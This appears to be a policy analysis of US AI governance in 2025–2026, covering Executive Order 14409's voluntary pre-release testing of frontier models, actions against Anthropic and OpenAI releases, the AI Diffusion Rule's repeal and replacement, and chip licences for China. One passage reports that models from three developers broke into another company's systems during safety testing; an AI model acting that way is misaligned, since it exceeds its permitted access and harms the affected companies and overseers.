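In December 2025, Trump still described Biden's AI order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government may examine frontier models before their release.

The main cause was Mythos Preview, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that this alarmed officials enough to reverse the White House's position on some safety measures. Biden's order had named this ability as an example of a serious risk, but in 2023 the danger was still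 mostly a forecast.

Trump nearly signed a stronger version of the order, but he cancelled a ceremony planned for 21 May, saying that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, noted reports that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. The Next Web described the abandoned draft as requiring a mandatory 90-day review, whereas TechTarget reported only that the government would have had up to 90 days. The final order cut the period to 30 days and made clear that companies could decline.

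In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) saw a sharp break. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, because the government still relied on voluntary evaluations and partnerships with companies. They disagree mostly about what to compare. Trump's view of the risk had changed a great deal since December, but he was still unwilling to impose a general legal duty on developers.

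### The new scheme beside the old duty

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework with developers. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that also protects military networks, decides this after consulting other officials.

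| | Reporting duty, 2023–2025 | Testing scheme, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, a public figure | Score on a classified cyber test |
| Timing | From the planning stage | Up to 30 days before release to outside partners |
| What the government receives | Reports on plans, security, ownership of weights and safety tests | Access to the model |
| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the DPA | None |
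| Recipient | BIS | Several agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Testing what a model can do measures its risk more directly than counting the operations used to train it. The NSA's test could catch a model that is very good at breaking into computers but falls below Biden's threshold. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and a developer that cannot see the test's threshold has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

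The government also gets better evidence, because officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. But the order covers only cyber abilities, leaving out the other dangers in Biden's definition, such as biological weapons. CAISI can examine some of these under its own voluntary agreements, but the order gives the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role in the new scheme.

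The 30 days run before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate power grids or banks. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually follows that stage, so the total delay can be longer than a month. For safety, the bigger weakness is that the review happens just before release, too late to prevent accidents during testing. In August 2026, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. The old reports would not have prevented such an accident either, but they would at least have told the government that a powerful model was on the way.

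Trump cited no particular statute for the scheme and did not need one, because the scheme imposes no duty on companies. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but that limit applies only to section 3. Trump preserved every power that agencies already had by law in section 5, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### June to December 2026

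On 12 June, before the framework existed, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to suspend exports of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported a fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because export law can treat sharing technology with them as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). By November it was offering a Fable model to the public again.

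A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A licensing regime sets rules for everyone who builds a certain kind of model, but Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the administration had created just the kind of regime that Trump's order had disclaimed. An order aimed at one company is arguably worse than a licensing regime, since other developers could not tell what would trigger one. Lawfare's commentary said that the action looked like an overreaction at best, and at worst like part of a campaign to punish Anthropic,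 which was already in dispute with the Pentagon.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, and OpenAI agreed. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that officials thought the model was about as capable as Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). The company said publicly that such vetting should not become the norm, and hoped to release the model widely within weeks.

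Washenko (2026) wrote "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. Formally, OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight and had good reason to expect the same. The government had no general power to approve releases, and Trump had signed an order disclaiming such a power less than a month earlier, yet it was choosing a model's customers. Biden's officials never used the mandatory reports to do anything comparable.

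The White House said that it had finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) found that it would not say what was in it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August officials went through it with selected companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited:

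- The framework covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- A covered model must have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither term clearly.
- During the 30 days the model sits in a high-security environment. Few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
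- Officials from several offices take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their finished form.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor had expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. If it does, the order may have changed less in practice than its critics or supporters assumed. Outsiders cannot check how the NSA sets its threshold or how often officials have found a serious problem, and a company that turned down a review would not have to disclose that. Later in September Trump obtained a voluntary safety pact from leading companies but did not explain how the government would monitor it.

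### The case for and against a voluntary design

The software industry liked the June order. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, praised its "voluntary and phased approach" for putting the protection of critical infrastructure first, TechTarget reported. A hospital or power company that gets a model early can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. A voluntary scheme is also quick to set up, because officials needed no new law and avoided the argument over whether the DPA allows the government to investigate AI safety. Companies that join willingly may be more helpful during a review, when testers depend on the developer's engineers.

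A company with something to hide can stay out of the scheme. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. So far, refusal by the leading companies looks like the smallest of these problems, because they depend on the government's goodwill. The exclusion of open models matters more, because a developer can cut off access to a closed model found to have a dangerous ability but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Biden's reporting duty had applied to both open and closed models.

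Others objected to the secrecy. The Next Web argued in August that classified tests and undisclosed thresholds create, in practice, a gate that companies can neither assess nor challenge. Nolan reported that smaller developers were unhappy too, and that critics thought Washington might be deciding who gets a head start. Classifying the cyber test itself makes sense, because developers could train models to do well on a published test and attackers could learn from it. It is much harder to see why the terms of participation should be secret. The order did not require that, and a company outside the August meetings could hardly decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it had not read.

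In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed two changes to the testing scheme. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. The paper therefore recommended using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, although using them would add time and cost. The paper also recommended that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not specify who qualifies. Both changes would make the reviews more credible, but developers could still choose not to take part.

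The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Opponents of the reporting duty in Biden's order had feared that it could do the same. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. Some of the industry now wants legislation as well. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress called on the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

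## The AI Diffusion Rule: dropped by announcement, repealed eighteen months later

Biden's officials also wanted some control over where companies could train frontier models. On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which used ECRA to regulate AI chips and the weights of some models. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries, but not to others, such as Malaysia and Brazil. The new rule extended the licence requirement to every country, then relaxed it for buyers the US government trusted more.

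### How the country limits worked

The rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and slower chips with enough computing power per unit of area, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. Servers containing such chips also needed a licence.

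Eighteen allies faced almost no restriction. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* names Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among them. Companies from these countries could mostly rely on a licence exception, and BIS would presume approval if they still had to apply. It would presume denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that this policy depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, so BIS would have treated a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore like its parent in Beijing.

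Most of the world fell between these extremes. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would presume approval for sales to each of these countries until they reached a total of 790,000,000 TPP for the years 2025 to 2027, and would presume denial after that. India had the same limit as Iceland. In H100s, it comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

That is about half the computing power at which Executive Order 14110 required a cluster to be reported. A country that put all 50,000 chips in one place could still have trained a model with 10^26 operations in about two months, at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The limit would have allowed fewer chips as they improved, because BIS set it in computing power. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has about 36,000 TPP, so a country could have bought only about 22,000 of them.

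A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the country's limit. A government could also raise its country's limit by as much as 100 per cent by making security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

### Approved data centres and model weights

The largest exception was for data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance. An operator from the United States or an allied country could apply once and then build in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American operators also had to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

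Operators from other countries could apply for approval in a single country, each with its own quota of up to about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the ordinary limit for a whole country. All approved operators had to meet security standards and report to BIS. The country limits therefore worked partly as leverage, since a company could buy far more chips if it accepted American conditions on how it ran its data centres.

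The rule also created what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) says they covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Biden had used for the reporting duty. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, but letting a foreign customer use a model through its developer's service would not, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. The rule did not cover open models, since anyone can already download them.

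A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, train a model and take the weights home without importing a chip. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the rule also required cloud companies to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and check whether the resulting weights could go to a country that required a licence. This duty covered only enormous training runs, so a Chinese customer could have avoided it by staying just below 10^26 operations.

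### The arguments over the rule

Nvidia was the rule's most prominent opponent. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that officials had drafted the rule's more than 200 pages in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Chip makers and cloud companies also argued that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones, and that other countries would then build their AI systems on standards set by China's suppliers.

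This argument depended heavily on how many chips China could make. If Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could not supply enough for Chinese developers, it would have few left to sell to Brazil or Indonesia. But the limits ran until the end of 2027, which gave Huawei time to expand, and customers plan data centres several years ahead.

Governments outside the group of 18 allies disliked being in a lower tier. The group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO. The European Commission said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration later adopted this complaint. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading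 them to second-tier status.

According to Kharon, which researches trade and sanctions risks, the Biden administration had called the rule "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Its defenders worried that smugglers were buying chips in countries that needed no licence and reselling them in China. The rule would have limited how many chips could be smuggled through any one country. Defenders also expected developers to build ever larger data centres wherever land and electricity were cheap, and wanted the best models and their weights to stay in places with strong security. Anthropic supported the rule for similar reasons. In April 2025 it asked the administration to reduce the exemption for small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

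The defenders were right that a control on China alone is hard to enforce if chips move freely everywhere else, but their solution was too broad. Poland and Malaysia had the same limit, although the evidence of smuggling pointed mainly to South-East Asia, and officials had to supervise sales to well over a hundred countries to stop leaks through a few. BIS had also left itself little time to adjust the rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day most of the compliance duties began.

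### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced in a press release that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had instructed enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later, but gave no date for either.

In the first version of the release, a PDF dated 12 May, the Commerce Department said that it had "initiated" a rescission. The second, a web page dated 13 May, uses "announced" instead. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used "initiated" at first and added a link to an updated release on 16 May. The difference is small, but "initiated" suggests that a legal procedure had begun. In January 2026 the department told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal the rule.

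BIS also softened its language on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It first said that using them anywhere in the world violated American export controls, but later only warned of the risks. A country that had just been freed from limits on American chips would not have welcomed a worldwide ban on the main alternative.

The release accompanied three guidance papers, which were all the administration had to put in the rule's place that day:

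- A policy statement covered chips used to train AI models for China and other embargoed countries. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a licence might be necessary if the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the customer rented the chips from a cloud company.
- Advice on smuggling listed warning signs in a customer's behaviour and the checks that sellers should make.
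- A paper on Chinese chips explained how General Prohibition 10 applied to them. This is a rule against buying, selling, using or servicing a product while knowing that somebody has broken export law in connection with it.

The papers interpreted existing law and left most ordinary training uncontrolled. A cloud company in Malaysia could still rent thousands of H100s to a Chinese company building a commercial chatbot. But the cloud company took a risk if the model might have military uses. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out, BIS said it might put such a company on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, even if the company had broken no export rule.

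Some older controls also remained. BIS still required licences for the countries on its earlier lists, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with which the administration was negotiating large chip deals. The administration also kept BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories issued the day after the AI Diffusion Rule was published. Factories had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, which made it harder for a Chinese designer to order one through a front company.

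### Eighteen months on paper

After the announcement, most exporters could ship to Poland or Brazil as before, and the Trump administration had no interest in punishing them. But the Code of Federal Regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the Commerce Department should have sent the rescission to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The department replied that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected that argument on 12 May 2026, because the department had set the rule aside for everyone and was acting as if it had already repealed it. The department had also said that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which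 made it hard to argue that the change was purely internal.

GAO's decision did not bring the rule back into use, and nobody could easily force the department to enforce it. But Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule and to decide how much risk they would accept. It also mentioned possible complications under General Prohibition 10. If a later administration decided that a shipment had been illegal, the companies that bought, financed or repaired the chips could be liable along with the exporter.

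A more serious problem concerned Chinese companies abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. For the more powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations and made it part of the worldwide requirement. When BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies had reason to wonder whether it had also suspended the older requirement.

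Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) shows that the requirement for less powerful AI chips had stayed in its original section, so it clearly still applied. Oddly, the doubt affected only the chips that mattered most for training frontier models.

The question became urgent on 29 May 2026, when an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began to circulate in Washington. BIS responded two days later, on Sunday. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad had continued throughout, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS was thus enforcing the relevant paragraph for companies from embargoed countries and ignoring it for everyone else.

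Not everyone in the government found this obvious. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported an internal dispute over whether the administration had left the gap open by accident. Officials also disagreed about whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, to Chinese-linked buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. The number of chips shipped this way, if any, is not public. BIS's interpretation is reasonable, since officials had never said they were relaxing the 2023 controls. But they had not said they were keeping them either, and for more than a year exporters had to work out from a press release whether the controls still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concluded that the pause was narrower than some companies might have assumed.

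Companies that had guessed wrong could now face penalties. BIS reminded them how to report their own violations. It also offered some relief to genuine data-centre operators, which could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", but Baker McKenzie noted that BIS did not define these operators. The relief was another statement of enforcement policy that BIS could withdraw at any time.

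The announcement was a quick and easy way to stop the AI Diffusion Rule because companies had not yet had to comply with it. The delay in repealing it did more harm. BIS could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing a short rule in May 2025 that restored the earlier text, but it wanted to combine the repeal with a replacement, which took another year and a half to agree on. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the expected replacement a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

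### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS skipped prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. For most countries, this restored the rules in force before January 2025. But Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One is an exception for manufacturing. A chip can cross several borders as one company makes it, another packages it and a third builds it into a server. Under the exception, companies do not need a separate licence for eligible movements during this process.

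BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its rule on foreign-made chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. BIS claims authority over such chips because their makers use American technology, software or equipment. Before 2025 this claim depended partly on where the chips were going, but it now covers every destination. BIS needed that scope for its new control, which covers chips sent to data centres anywhere abroad.

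#### The limit on remote computing

The new control closes a gap that BIS had created. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

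Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

This is a low limit for frontier training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could still train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. It would take 760 chips about five months to do the same training.

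Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Its owner or operator may then need the licence, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS will decide applications case by case.

Data centres that were already supplying this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of its existing rules, but that is hard to reconcile with its 2009 and 2014 advice. Morrison Foerster says BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements. Operators that relied on the old advice have a reasonable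 complaint, but the threat to withhold future chips gives them a strong incentive to comply rather than sue.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can usually also train a language model, so an operator has to know what its customers are running.

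#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

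This requirement does not cover chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes this as a carve-out for large American cloud companies. It gives them a clear advantage in Malaysia over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence. The American companies are still subject to the separate limit on computing for Chinese customers.

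BIS tightened the rule for chip factories too. Designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip. Without this change, a company unable to buy Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and ordered them from a factory abroad.

### How much of the old purpose the new rule restores

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
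|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Every country, with exceptions | Countries on the earlier lists and five more |
| Main numerical limit | About 50,000 H100s for each middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | About 760 H100s' worth of computing for companies from embargoed countries |
| American cloud companies | Limits on the share of their computing outside the US and allied countries | Exempt from the five-country requirement, subject to reporting |
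| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Checks on the weights of models above 10^26 operations | Licence above the limit, except for recommender systems |
| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | No general control |
| Enforcement | None | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The new rule does more than the old one to stop Chinese companies from training large models abroad. Biden's officials tried to control the result of a very large training run, but a cloud company might recognise such a run only after it had begun. BIS now controls the chips before they reach the data centre, at a scale far below what frontier training needs. The five-country requirement also concentrates BIS's staff on places where officials suspect smuggling, instead of spreading them across most of the world.

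The limit is less effective against Chinese companies that only want to run finished models. Training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication, but a company can answer users' questions from many separate data centres. It could stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected centres. The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States, because chips used inside the country are never exported. Biden's plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models got no further than a draft.

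Smuggling will also test the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had reached China. If that is even roughly right, a great many chips got past controls already in force. Licences for Malaysia and Singapore may reduce the flow, but smugglers can switch to a country that is not on the list. A limit for every country would have slowed this by capping each new route.

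The administration did not try to restore the AI Diffusion Rule's other main aim, keeping most of the world's frontier computing in the United States and allied countries. India, Poland and Switzerland can now buy as many chips as they can afford. American cloud companies can put any share of their computing abroad, subject to the older country lists and the limit on Chinese customers. Foreign operators outside the listed countries no longer need approval to expand, so they have lost one reason to accept American security standards. Trump's officials saw the change as an advantage because they wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. For anyone worried about model weights being stolen from a poorly guarded data centre, it is the largest difference between the two rules.

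The repeal also removed the only general export control on model weights. Commerce could still restrict particular models, as it had in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two. Under the old rule, however, a developer could have found out in advance whether its model needed a licence.

According to SemiAnalysis's figures in the same summary, within about two weeks of the new rule Nvidia had told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, banks had put related loans on hold, and customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. These are early figures from one research firm, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS grants licences. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has suggested that companies use them to challenge the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the way BIS adds linked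 data centres together.

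## Chip licences for China from the H20 to the H200

The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement mainly concerned countries other than China. Exporters had needed licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration dropped that requirement. But between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, agreed to resume them for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast. BIS rewrote a published export rule only for the last of these changes.

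### How the chips compare

BIS's October 2023 rules restricted AI chips mainly on the basis of TPP. Nvidia therefore designed the H20 for China with slow processing, which kept it under the limits, and fast memory, which the limits didn't cover. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and its processing speed was far above the limits. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also had a faster chip, the MI325X, and a slower one for China, the MI308.

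| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | Sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | 4.0 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4.8 | Licence required, case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6.0 | Licence required, case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8.0 | Licence required, presumption of denial |

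Roic AI (2025) put the H200's performance at roughly six times the H20's, which is close to the ratio of their TPP:

15,800 ÷ 2,370 = 6.7

But the H200 reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast as the H20. Processing speed matters most for training, while a chip running a finished model often spends more of its time reading the weights from memory. The H200 was therefore a much bigger improvement for Chinese companies that wanted to train new models than for those that only wanted to run existing ones.

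### From a letter to a rule

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China or to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The published limits used neither measure, but BIS did not have to change them because it imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter. The public learned of the requirement when Nvidia warned investors. AMD said it faced a similar one for the MI308.

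On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that it would receive licences. BIS normally decides licence applications after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but here officials gave the assurance before the applications had been decided. Lutnick said the administration had made the sales part of a trade deal over magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had been holding back.

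The government began granting the licences in August. By then Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. Lawyers quickly questioned whether the arrangement was legal. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The deal raised very little from Nvidia. By early 2026 Nvidia had earned about $60 million under its H20 licences, and a 15 per cent share of that is about $9 million. AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

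On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25 per cent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips stayed off limits. The announcement did not make any sale legal, because exporters still needed a licence, and BIS's published policy was to presume denial for another five weeks.

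BIS changed that policy on 15 January 2026. The new rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes a second, limits that the MI325X only just meets. It also sets conditions, which Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describe:

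- The exporter has to show that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. It can send China no more than half as much computing power, for each product, as it has sold in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export law, including checks on its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.

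The testing requirement also let the government collect its 25 per cent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese customer would not normally pass through the United States. The licences required it to go there first for inspection. On 14 January, Trump had signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for chips that stayed in American data centres. Nvidia therefore paid at the border, and BIS did not have to charge for the licence.

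Nvidia says it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers, but it could probably afford to pay it. Its gross margin across all products was 75 per cent in mid-2026, so a chip sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If the H200 had the same margin and customs officials applied the tariff to its full price, Nvidia would still have made a gross profit of about $50 on a $100 sale.

| Date | Decision | Instrument | Did the published export rules change? |
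|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Is-informed letter | No |
| July 2025 | Licences promised | Private assurance that Nvidia disclosed | No |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 per cent of revenue | Individual licences and an unpublished deal | No |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for 25 per cent | Social media post | No |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | BIS rule | Yes |
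| January 2026 | 25 per cent tariff | Presidential proclamation | No |
| From February 2026 | H200 sales approved | Individual licences | No |

Even the January rule commits BIS to very little, because officials could go back to refusing nearly every application without changing it.

### What the House committee published

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, so the public cannot easily follow a policy made through them. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release BIS's records on AI chips for China. ECRA allows such a release when secrecy would be against the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed in the act's history.

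Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent, between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if each approved chip had only the H200's total processing performance (TPP), together they would provide about 13.9 billion TPP. That is more than 17 times the three-year limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for India or Poland.

EconoTimes lists the largest approvals:

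| Chinese group | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000 chips, about two-thirds of the total. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS used a standard maximum. ByteDance and Tencent could get twice as many because BIS also let AMD supply their subsidiaries. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 75,000 H200s covered by a single approval could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run under Biden's rules, in under six weeks.

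The records do not show that any of these chips reached China. BIS's tables, dated 11 May 2026, describe the transactions as "Approved, not shipped".

### How many chips arrived

Deliveries of the H200 to China started slowly. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported on 24 February, two months after Trump's decision, that Nvidia had sold none there. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that by May the US government had cleared about ten companies to buy the chip but none had received any. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that a "very small quantity" had arrived.

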